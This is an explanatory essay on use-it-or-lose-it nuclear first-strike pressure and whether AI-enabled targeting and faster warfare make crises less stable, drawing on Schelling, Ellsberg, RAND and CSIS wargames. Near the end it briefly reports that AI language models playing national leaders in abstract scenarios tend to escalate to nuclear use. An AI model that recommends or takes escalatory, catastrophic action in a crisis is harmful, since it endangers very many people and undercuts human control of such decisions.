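# Use-it-or-lose-it first-strike pressure and AI in nuclear crises

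## What use-it-or-lose-it pressure is and how it could start an unwanted war

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive for a nuclear-armed state to fire its weapons now because an enemy might otherwise destroy them. Strategists have worried about it since the 1950s. Since about 2017, some have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes it stronger by helping armed forces find hidden weapons and by speeding up war.

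In a hypothetical crisis, two neighbouring states, A and B, each have a few dozen nuclear missiles, mostly on mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire a missile and survive by moving and hiding. A border clash has killed soldiers on both sides, and both governments would like it to end. A sends its launchers out of their garages so that B cannot destroy them all at once. B sees them leave and puts its own missiles on alert, since A would also move its launchers before an attack. That evening, A's generals report that B's drones seem to be following the launchers and that half of them might be destroyed by morning. A's leaders still do not want war, but they now have a reason to start one. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a study for the American research institute RAND, lists this pressure among the ways a conventional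 threat could turn into nuclear war, because the threatened side may feel that it has to use its weapons before it loses them.

### Why it matters whether weapons survive

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's attack and be used to retaliate. When both sides have second-strike forces big enough to wreck the other's society, an all-out attack by either destroys both, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. Geist and Lohn point out that this was a condition the Cold War superpowers found themselves in and hoped to escape, rather than a strategy.

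The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to how much of it would survive an attack. Schelling (1980) gives an example in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attacker, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it targets. If the state owns 200, the attacker needs a little over 200 to get it below 100. If it owns 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot check between salvos which missiles it has hit. It also assumes that the attacker knows where the missiles are, which is why states work so hard to hide them.

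Strategic stability usually means that no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, which is how the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) defines it in a 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation. Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns crises. It means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. Definitions of strategic stability vary. Geist and Lohn say it exists when adversaries have no significant incentive for "provocative behavior". Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), says it exists when states perceive a stable balance of power and so have no need to start or escalate a war unless they do it deliberately.

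A state may strike first preemptively, because it believes the enemy is about to attack, or preventively, because it expects the enemy to be more dangerous later. Israel's attack on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai in 1967 is the textbook case of preemption, while its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive. Use-it-or-lose-it pressure mostly concerns preemption, because A's generals fear an imminent attack rather than the arsenal B might have in ten years.

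### Retaliation is not automatic

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued against the view, held by many people in the 1950s, that two nuclear arsenals simply cancelled each other out. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if Russia had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, it would be mad to attack an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if the bombers were at ten different places, in shelters that could survive at the very edge of the bomb crater, each would have only about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack on it.

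Deterrence therefore requires a force that can strike second, and Wohlstetter listed six requirements that such a force must meet to retaliate. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. It must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must reach enemy territory, pass the defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Failing any one of the six prevents retaliation. Wohlstetter thought missile submarines, for instance, were very good at surviving but rather bad at receiving orders.

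He also argued that striking first can look sane to leaders who weigh it against waiting. For a state that faces disastrous defeat in a smaller war, or expects an attack, striking may be less risky than waiting. He compared the worst case, in which each side can destroy the other's power to retaliate, to a gun duel in a Western, where only the side that shoots first has a reasonable hope of surviving.

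Higher alert, dispersal and mobility protect weapons, but Wohlstetter conceded that they also make an unintended war somewhat more likely. Launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation when sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land, also carries this risk. A state that can do this worries less about whether its missiles would survive, but it has only minutes to decide whether the report is true. If it fires on a false report, it has launched a first strike. Bombers can turn back, but Wohlstetter noted that no way of recalling a missile is safe from technical failure. SIPRI says that Russia and the United States have a launch-on-warning posture and that France does not. China and India, it adds, typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would take longer to fire.

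### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

So vulnerable weapons give each side a reason to fear the other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which became a chapter of his book, Schelling (1958) found that these two fears only sometimes reinforce each other.

Thomas Schelling starts with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder means to shoot. Or he may shoot because he thinks the householder expects him to, and so on. Intuitively, a temptation to shoot that is too small to act on should grow with each round of this reasoning until someone fires.

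Schelling tried to reproduce the effect with two players who calculate their best move. Each gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 from a successful surprise attack, −0.5 from suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once, so both prefer peace. He then gave each player a fixed probability of attacking even when it should not, whether from irrationality, a mistake or a real preference for war, and let both players know the figures. If the probability is 0.2 for each and a player's rival means to hold back, holding back is worth 0.64 to that player and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If one player's probability rises to 0.8, the other does better by attacking (0.1 against −0.14). The first player knows this, so both attack. With these payoffs, the tipping point is 0.5. Below it, the fear adds nothing to the original danger, and above it attack is certain, so the danger never grows round by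 round.

To get the spiral, he had to change how the players behave. Suppose the householder may shoot out of nervousness, and gets more nervous the more likely he thinks the burglar is to shoot. The burglar sees this and gets more nervous too, which frightens the householder further, so each one's probability of shooting raises the other's. A government can behave this way even if nobody in it becomes nervous. If a council votes on whether to attack, its members differ in how much danger they think justifies an attack, and chance partly decides who turns up, then the probability of a majority for attack rises with the apparent danger.

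The version most relevant to AI concerns warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, for example by mistaking a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A state that thinks an attack has become more probable will sensibly accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real attacks. But its false alarms can trigger a launch of its own missiles, so its rival is now in more danger and accepts more false alarms too. Depending on the numbers, this cycle either levels off or keeps escalating. Even if it levels off, both sides are worse off than if they had agreed to respond less readily to warnings. Such an agreement is hard to enforce because neither side can see the other's instructions for interpreting radar. Schelling allowed for an exception, in which a rival's higher alert can push a state towards caution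 because the rival is harder to surprise and attacking it by mistake would do the attacker more harm.

He concluded that the balance between two sides' weapons is stable only when neither can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. He therefore wrote that the United States had to look for ways to detect Soviet missile submarines, but perhaps ought to hope that no such way existed.

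### A threshold for striking first

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, turned Wohlstetter's comparison of risks into a formula. What follows is a simplified version, and its numbers are made up for illustration. A state puts probability p on being attacked. If it strikes first, it loses L1. If it waits and the enemy strikes, it loses L2. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. Waiting costs p × L2 on average and striking costs L1 for certain, so the state strikes when

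p > L1 / L2

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk".

| Whose forces are vulnerable | L1 | L2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 80 | 100 | 0.8 |
| The state's own | 80 | 160 | 0.5 |
| Both sides' | 40 | 160 | 0.25 |

When neither side's forces are vulnerable, striking first barely helps because plenty of the rival's weapons survive to retaliate. Leaders would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that the rival was going to attack before striking first made sense. If the state's own forces become vulnerable, an enemy strike does more harm because the state also loses its weapons, and with them its means of limiting what comes next. If the rival's forces are vulnerable too, striking first prevents much of the retaliation, and it starts to make sense when leaders think there is a 25 per cent chance of an attack.

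When one side's weapons are vulnerable, both sides' thresholds fall. In the middle row, the rival's own weapons are still safe, but it would now lose only 40 by striking first, compared with 100 if it waits and is attacked, so its threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Ellsberg had in mind the plan to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them, so they would do little to disrupt a well-planned Soviet first strike, but they would make an American first strike much more damaging. Both thresholds would fall, so adding the missiles could make the United States less safe.

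The thresholds also affect p. Suppose each state knows that alarming reports could leave the other's estimate of p anywhere between 0 and 0.6, with all values equally likely. When both thresholds are 0.8, no report can lead either state to strike, so neither has to worry that the other will strike out of fear. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of exceeding the threshold is 1 in 6 for the state with vulnerable forces and 1 in 3 for its rival. Each figure is still below the other side's threshold, so both can wait. With both thresholds at 0.25, the chance is 7 in 12, or about 0.58. Each state now has reason to put p at 0.58, more than twice its threshold, merely because it knows how the other decides. Both strike, though neither wanted a war or had been planning an attack. Ellsberg suggested, without working it out, that Schelling's reciprocal fear matters most when both critical risks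 are low.

These thresholds assume that a state loses nothing by waiting if no nuclear attack comes, but it may be losing a conventional war in the meantime. If waiting brings a loss of 20 even without a nuclear attack, the lowest threshold drops from 0.25 to about 0.14. On the other hand, the model includes only striking and waiting, and a frightened government has other options that could make it less likely to strike. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared the expected losses from striking first and from waiting for the American and Soviet forces of the time, and found no undue instability. It suggested that merely cutting the number of weapons might make things worse, because the types of weapon and the way states base them matter more.

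### The argument about AI

The argument about AI takes over most of this reasoning. SIPRI makes a version of it. Horowitz sets it out alongside the objections, and thinks there is not yet the evidence to decide between them. It has three premises:

1. AI can make second-strike forces vulnerable. Drones and other sensors, with software to combine what they pick up, could follow mobile launchers and perhaps submarines closely enough for an enemy to destroy them. In the model, this raises L2 for the state that owns the weapons and lowers L1 for its enemy.
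2. Faster warfare leaves leaders too little time. They may have to estimate p from warnings they cannot check, or adopt launch on warning beforehand because they expect to have no time later. The extreme case is what the analyst Paul Scharre calls a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate against each other faster than people can intervene.
3. A state that fears for its forces will fire first rather than do something else. The model does not show this; it assumes it, by offering the state nothing else to do but wait.

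## Whether AI can find and destroy hidden nuclear forces

The first premise is that AI can make second-strike forces vulnerable. To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a possible launcher, identify it, track it, send its position to a weapon and hit it. If each of the five steps works 95 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works only 77 per cent of the time. The attacker also has to do this to nearly every nuclear weapon the enemy has, at almost the same moment, because the enemy can fire back with whatever survives.

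AI helps most with identifying and tracking. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and software can review them much faster. States also parade their launchers in public, which gives developers pictures to train the software on. By ruling out most of the places where a launcher might be, AI could shrink the area to search and bomb, possibly by orders of magnitude. Geist and Lohn describe an earlier American project, from the late 1980s, that would have used the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to strike Soviet mobile missiles.

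### How quickly a launcher gets away

States protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, and by hiding them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that more accurate weapons have made hardening less effective and better remote sensing has made hiding harder. Silos do not move, so an attacker with accurate enough missiles hardly needs AI to find them. AI matters more for finding mobile launchers and submarines.

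Sensing has improved quickly, as Fetter and Sankaran (2024) show in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* by comparing two generations of satellites. The French SPOT satellites launched from 1986 to 1993 weighed 1,800 kg, cost $200 million to build and had a resolution of 10 metres. The SkySats of the American company Planet weigh 110 kg, cost less than $5 million and have a resolution of half a metre. Two SPOT satellites could photograph a given place once a day. Planet's 21 SkySats can do so six times a day on average, and the company plans to increase this to as many as 30 times a day.

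Thirty visits a day still leave gaps of 48 minutes. The table shows the effect of a gap if a launcher drives at 40 km/h and each weapon destroys everything within 4 km. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Time since last sighting | Distance it could have gone | Area it could be in | Weapons needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.3 km | 6 km² | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 3 |
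| 48 minutes | 32 km | 3,200 km² | 64 |
| 4 hours | 160 km | 80,000 km² | 1,600 |

The last column divides the area by the 50 km² that one weapon destroys. The circles that the weapons destroy have to overlap to leave no gaps, so the ten-minute case takes about six weapons. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes the true area smaller, but it still grows quickly with time.

The weapon's flight time adds to the gap. Geist and Lohn report a more detailed RAND model that also accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing. With a ten-minute flight, covering one launcher takes three W88 warheads (475 kilotons each) or five W76 warheads (100 kilotons each), so covering 100 launchers takes 300 or 500. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by need only one or two per launcher, and if the flight takes only a few minutes, even conventional weapons could be enough.

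AI could bring these numbers down by keeping the launcher in view and correcting the weapon's course, because they would then depend on the time since the last correction. But this requires a sensor that can see the launcher, a radio link that works despite jamming, and a weapon that can steer late in its flight. Better software would help with the steering, but the sensor would still have to be somewhere it could see the launcher.

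Getting weapons close enough to strike is also hard. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h covers 30 km in two minutes, so a two-minute strike has to start within about 30 km of the launcher. That's much easier against a small country than against launchers deep inside Russia or China. Even with weapons in place, Geist and Lohn expect the attacker to have only minutes to strike, which would pressure it to act. A state with such weapons gathering around its borders could also face use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest verifiable agreements to keep these weapons a certain distance from mobile launchers. The AI itself would be harder to limit, though some experts RAND consulted thought states could monitor and control the vehicles that carry the sensors.

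### Destroying nearly all of them

Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.6 per cent. For an even chance of destroying all 100, the attacker needs a 99.3 per cent chance of destroying each one, and for a nine-in-ten chance it needs 99.9 per cent.

The 0.6 per cent figure assumes that the misses are unrelated. If one kind of decoy fools the software everywhere, the attack tends to work or fail as a whole. That makes destroying every launcher more likely, but it also makes it more likely that dozens survive.

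Horowitz doubts that an attacker could get near these figures. The attacker has to track every launcher across a large country, pass their positions to the strike forces and then launch, and the launchers move in the meantime. Tracking and striking simultaneously would solve this, but he thinks relying on that puts a lot of faith in uncertain technologies. Winter-Levy adds that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real targets. The attacker would have to guess whether its chance of destroying each launcher was 95 or 99.9 per cent, and could find out only by starting a nuclear war.

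Missile defence could stop a few of the warheads that survive a first strike. Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has 44 interceptors, each 55 per cent accurate. If none were fired at decoys, they would stop about 24 warheads. A single missile submarine can carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy.

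### Decoys and deception

RAND's study drew on three workshops in May and June 2017, at which AI researchers, nuclear specialists and officials discussed what AI might do by 2040. At the second, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks (which learn to produce convincing fakes), disagreed. It argued that most machine learning is open to manipulation, so states could use such methods to hide their launchers. Participants in the third workshop preferred the cruder defence of attacking the sensors and the communications network rather than the AI.

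Geist and Lohn sorted the experts into three camps. "Complacents" thought that collecting the data and telling launchers from decoys would still be too hard for AI in 2040. "Alarmists" thought that AI would expose existing forces, or that enemies would believe it could, and that this belief alone might be bad enough. "Subversionists" expected states to find ways of fooling the AI. A state that is sure it can do this can trust its second-strike force again.

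The Complacents' doubts about the software look weaker now. In 2018 Geist and Lohn called recognizing targets and merging data from different sensors "forbiddingly difficult". In 2026 the United States used AI to help strike more than a thousand targets in a day. Sorting through images and reports is probably no longer the main obstacle.

AI can't make up for information that the attacker's sensors don't collect. A launcher in a tunnel leaves nothing in a satellite image for software to find. If a decoy looks exactly like a launcher to every sensor the attacker has, the attacker can't tell them apart either. But better AI makes it harder for the defender to build a convincing decoy, because it can compare photographs, radar, heat and radio signals, and the decoy then has to match a real launcher in all of them.

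Still, hiding is often cheap. Lalwani lists netting over roads, dummy vehicles, and short moves at night or under cloud. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness, but Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that states already have, or could cheaply buy, countermeasures that work against them too. It concluded that such satellites were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles enough to upset strategic stability. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald said that scholars vastly underestimate the difficulty of tracking launchers because they assume that states operate them badly.

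Decoys also use up warheads. If a state adds 400 convincing dummies to its 100 launchers, an attacker that must use three W88s on each target needs 1,500 instead of 300. The defender can use new technology too. Fetter and Sankaran point out that large groups of small satellites, which help an attacker search, could also give the defender early warning and communications that are harder to destroy.

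### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than launchers. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies rely mostly on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might combine faint traces from sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and satellite radar that detects surface wakes. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the sensors found.

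*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Only AI improved detection, by getting more out of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. Sanchez calls this gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), whom Winter-Levy cites, expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

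Much of the difficulty of finding submarines has little to do with AI. Horowitz points out that underwater drones are small, have little power and can hardly communicate through water. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow waters, but monitoring even those would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve first. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most areas, which helps submarines hide. A navy can also mislead listeners by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

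But according to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Lieber and Press use this record to argue that submarines can be vulnerable. A review of their article for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objected that the record leaves the vulnerability of modern submarines uncertain. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. In March 2026 Horowitz told a US congressional commission that his conclusions about China's underwater drones and its "Transparent Oceans" initiative were tentative because so little information was public.

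### Hunting launchers in Iraq and Iran

Wars against countries without nuclear weapons provide some evidence. In 1991, American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Crews reported destroying dozens, but the official American survey of the air war could not confirm that they had destroyed any, and many of the supposed launchers were probably decoys or ordinary lorries. By its own count, Israel destroyed about half of Iran's launchers in the twelve-day war of June 2025, but Iran kept firing until the ceasefire.

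The United States and Israel used AI on a much larger scale in the war they began against Iran in February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, with help from the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence and command. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) credits AI with speeding up the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. But the strike totals cover targets of every kind, so they don't show how many launchers the attackers found or how much AI helped to find them.

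Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still striking American forces in the region. AP's *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026) counted Iranian strikes on more than two dozen American bases. Ben Ari (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site Ynet, reported that in November the United States estimated Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of its prewar stock. This estimate can't be used to calculate a kill rate, because it gives little information about launchers and an Israeli official said that Iran was rearming. But it does show that the campaign had not disarmed Iran.

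The attackers could return for months to targets they had missed, which they could not do in a nuclear war. But they used conventional weapons, which have to land much closer to a launcher to destroy it than a nuclear warhead does. Striking many targets quickly is also a different task from destroying every weapon of one kind. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

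### If one country gets far ahead in AI

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that cost has been the main barrier to a disarming strike. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design work, engineering and paperwork that make military equipment expensive, and cut its cost tenfold. A country with a large lead could then afford enough radar satellites to watch the whole world almost continuously, which would close the gaps in coverage that let launchers escape. It could add satellites with lasers that might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles its strike missed.

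The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out a given amount of spending by the other. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the advantage shifts to the defender. A rival without the same AI could build more silos and submarines, but each would cost more to build than the leading country would spend to overcome it.

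That example requires a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's price. A tenfold fall, which Pimpale predicts for military equipment, would only make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold fall looks hard to achieve. At the two launch companies whose accounts he uses, 31 to 51 per cent of spending goes on making and launching what they sell. If AI made all their research and administration free, their costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale expects production to get cheaper too, because much of a component's price covers engineering and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

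AI already does much of the work in software and has made discoveries in mathematics and physics, so it's easier to believe that it will make engineering cheaper than that it will make production cheaper. It's less clear that spending on satellites would beat spending on nets and dummy lorries, and Sanchez's results suggest that space-based sensors won't expose submarines however many a country buys. A big lead would still matter most if it came suddenly. Building satellites and interceptors normally takes years, which gives a rival time to respond, but Lalwani concedes that very fast progress in AI could change her conclusions about deterrence.

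### Large and small arsenals

In *The end of MAD?*, Glaser (2025) introduced a set of studies of these technologies and judged that American prospects of limiting the damage from a major power's retaliation were "poor and declining". SIPRI likewise expects large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term, because an attacker has to deal with submarines, silos and airbases as well as launchers. It thinks smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

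A disarming strike is much easier against a small arsenal. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of a force of ten, compared with 0.6 per cent for a force of 100. Against the smaller force, the attacker would also need fewer warheads and could hope to intercept the one or two missiles that survived.

A state that builds the ability to find and destroy a small nuclear arsenal can still alarm states with larger ones. Geist and Lohn write that the United States wants to be able to track a minor nuclear power's launchers, and that Russia and China fear the same technology could one day threaten theirs. SIPRI thinks China is probably expanding its arsenal partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous.

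## How faster warfare shortens the time to decide

A state whose weapons are hard to find could still feel pressure to use them if it had too little time to work out what was happening. This second premise combines three claims. Automated systems might escalate against each other before anyone can stop them. Leaders who fear losing a war within hours might hand decisions to machines or act early. A fast conventional attack might look like the start of a disarming strike.

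### Flash crashes and flash wars

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, takes the idea of a flash war from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to Partnoy's *Don't Blink*. American regulators traced the crash partly to a program that one fund used to sell 75,000 futures contracts. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Each program worked roughly as its owner had designed it to. The slide ended after the futures exchange's circuit breaker stopped trading for five seconds.

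Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe what might happen if two states deployed swarms of armed drones close together in a crisis. Each swarm's software would have a fraction of a second to react to signs of attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. If one swarm mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fired, the other would respond, correctly, to a real attack. Neither state could have tested beforehand how the two swarms would interact, because neither has the other's software.

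War also has no equivalent of a stock market's circuit breaker, as Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018). A stock exchange can halt every trader at once, and after the flash crash the exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices. Altmann and Sauer note that no authority has such power over two hostile states. A state that pauses alone may lose its forces to the one that doesn't, and losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed.

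The analogy with automated trading is weaker on speed. A program can make thousands of trades that arrive almost instantly, but drones and missiles have to travel, and many can be used only once. Two swarms that start 2 km apart and fly toward each other at 100 km/h each meet in 36 seconds, while a cruise missile flying at 900 km/h from a base 600 km away takes 40 minutes. A flash war could therefore use up the forces already in range and then slow to the pace at which reinforcements arrive. Cyberattacks and jamming are the main exceptions, because they can reach distant targets almost at once.

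There is little direct evidence on whether faster warfare shortens the time to decide. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, and that American Patriot batteries were involved in friendly-fire accidents in 2003. But armed forces have seldom used these systems in their automatic modes, and he expects fighting at machine speed along a whole front to be several decades away.

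A clash between drones is also several decisions away from nuclear use. Commanders would have to send in more forces, one government would have to attack targets that matter to the other's nuclear forces, and the other's leaders would have to decide to fire. Unless a state has automated its launch decision, people can stop at any of these points, though software could still push them to decide faster. In a fictional account published by NDU Press (2018), a US–Chinese war goes nuclear without any fully autonomous weapons, after a build-up that includes a collision at sea, a hedge fund's cancelled order and a protest that gets more than ten million hits on social media.

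### The fear of losing quickly

Horowitz's article "When Speed Kills" (2019) is about how speed changes leaders' incentives. If autonomous weapons react faster than weapons that wait for a person, a state that keeps people in every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and so may delegate more than it would like. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Scharre often quotes on this point, asked how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are faster but bad.

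Speed can also reward the side that attacks first, because its rival may not get the chance to recover. Horowitz extended this to nuclear weapons in 2026. Leaders may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear use, or being killed before they can make one. These fears could push them to adopt launch on warning or to let commanders fire without further orders. Time pressure also makes people rely more on snap judgments.

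In the simplified version of Ellsberg's model, a loss of 20 from waiting cut the lowest threshold for striking first from 0.25 to about 0.14. If a fast conventional war raises that loss to 35, the threshold falls to 0.04. Striking first still brings a loss of 40, which is only 5 more than the loss from waiting even if no nuclear attack comes.

Horowitz also argued that leaders might hold back because they doubt their own autonomous weapons or don't know how the enemy's would respond, according to Grauer (2020) in *Article Review 137*. In 2026 he added that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, and that armed forces dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. He expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI, so faster warfare should most worry states with small, exposed arsenals.

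Fast targeting did not lead to a quick defeat in Iran, either. But this might not reassure a frightened government, and Horowitz thinks leaders' beliefs about speed matter more than the speed itself.

### When a conventional attack looks like a disarming strike

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share bases, sensors or command systems, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington ran a wargame that shows how this could happen. In the game, which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes, two nuclear-armed rivals, Green and Purple, fall out over Green's ally, Orange.

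1. Purple fires cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, and four of Green's military advisers die.
2. Green chooses a limited military response.
3. Purple launches conventional strikes on Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, bomber airfields and the ports that support its submarines. Hitting these makes sense in a conventional war, because they all help Green to fight one.
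4. Green loses a tenth of its air and naval forces. It also loses some of the sensors that would warn it of a nuclear attack, and Purple has hit bases that its nuclear forces may need.
5. Purple threatens to expand its strikes, perhaps with nuclear weapons, if Green hits back.

Green's leaders now have to judge whether Purple is trying to win the conventional war or to disarm them, and they have fewer sensors to check with than they had that morning.

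AI could speed up these steps even if people make every decision. If Purple took two weeks to work through its target list, Green could watch which targets it avoided, and diplomats could ask what it was doing. If Purple hit everything in one night, Green would see only the result. Software that ranks targets by military value might also put a radar near the top of the list without anyone asking how Green would interpret its loss.

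This is the most convincing of the three claims because it requires the fewest assumptions about machines. But it depends on what the attacker chooses to hit. A state that knows which radars and command posts serve its enemy's nuclear forces can leave them alone, though doing so gives up some military advantage. Altmann and Sauer worry that swarms will make such targets easier to attack. They argue that even an attacker with no hope of disarming its enemy could cause alarm by having the means to try.

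### What wargames have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND study, used a wargame set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies all had many autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give these systems. Fukuda described the players' moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The United States and Japan then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. On its AI's advice, China next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the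 blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship, and shot down unmanned aircraft hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

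RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In Fukuda's account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The Americans could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and China may have thought that destroying unmanned ships and aircraft was low-risk. The fully autonomous missile defences were the closest thing in the game to a flash-war trigger, but they triggered no escalation. Nobody used nuclear weapons. Without a matching game in which the same players had no autonomous systems, it's impossible to know whether they would have escalated anyway. RAND itself recommended more games.

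The 29 players in the CSIS game, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, were randomly assigned to two groups. Both played Green against the same scripted moves, but only one group knew how much AI Purple had. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But after the large conventional attack, the players who knew less about Purple's AI hit back harder, while staying below the nuclear threshold. They hoped a show of strength would end the fighting.

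So uncertainty about a rival's AI may make a conventional war worse, which would put more entangled targets at risk. The game is much weaker evidence about speed. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so there was no comparison with a rival that lacked it, and there were so few players that a fairly large difference could have gone undetected.

Some later games are based on a disputed assumption. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in which an AI-enabled defensive system causes a crisis between the United States and China. Because the crisis was scripted, the game could show how people respond to one but not how likely one is.

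Other researchers have let AI models play the leaders. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and concluded that nobody yet knows why such players escalate. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* accepts that language models tend to use nuclear weapons against each other in abstract scenarios, but finds that this reveals little about real-world escalation. These games are more relevant to whether leaders should take advice from AI than to whether fast weapons leave leaders too little time.

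### Whether AI could give leaders more time

AI might also slow a crisis down. Horowitz points out that software that detects a missile launch sooner would give leaders longer to think, and Scharre agrees there is a legitimate case for this. Ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, so AI can save at most the part of that time people now spend on detection and analysis. It may help more by checking alarms against other sensors.

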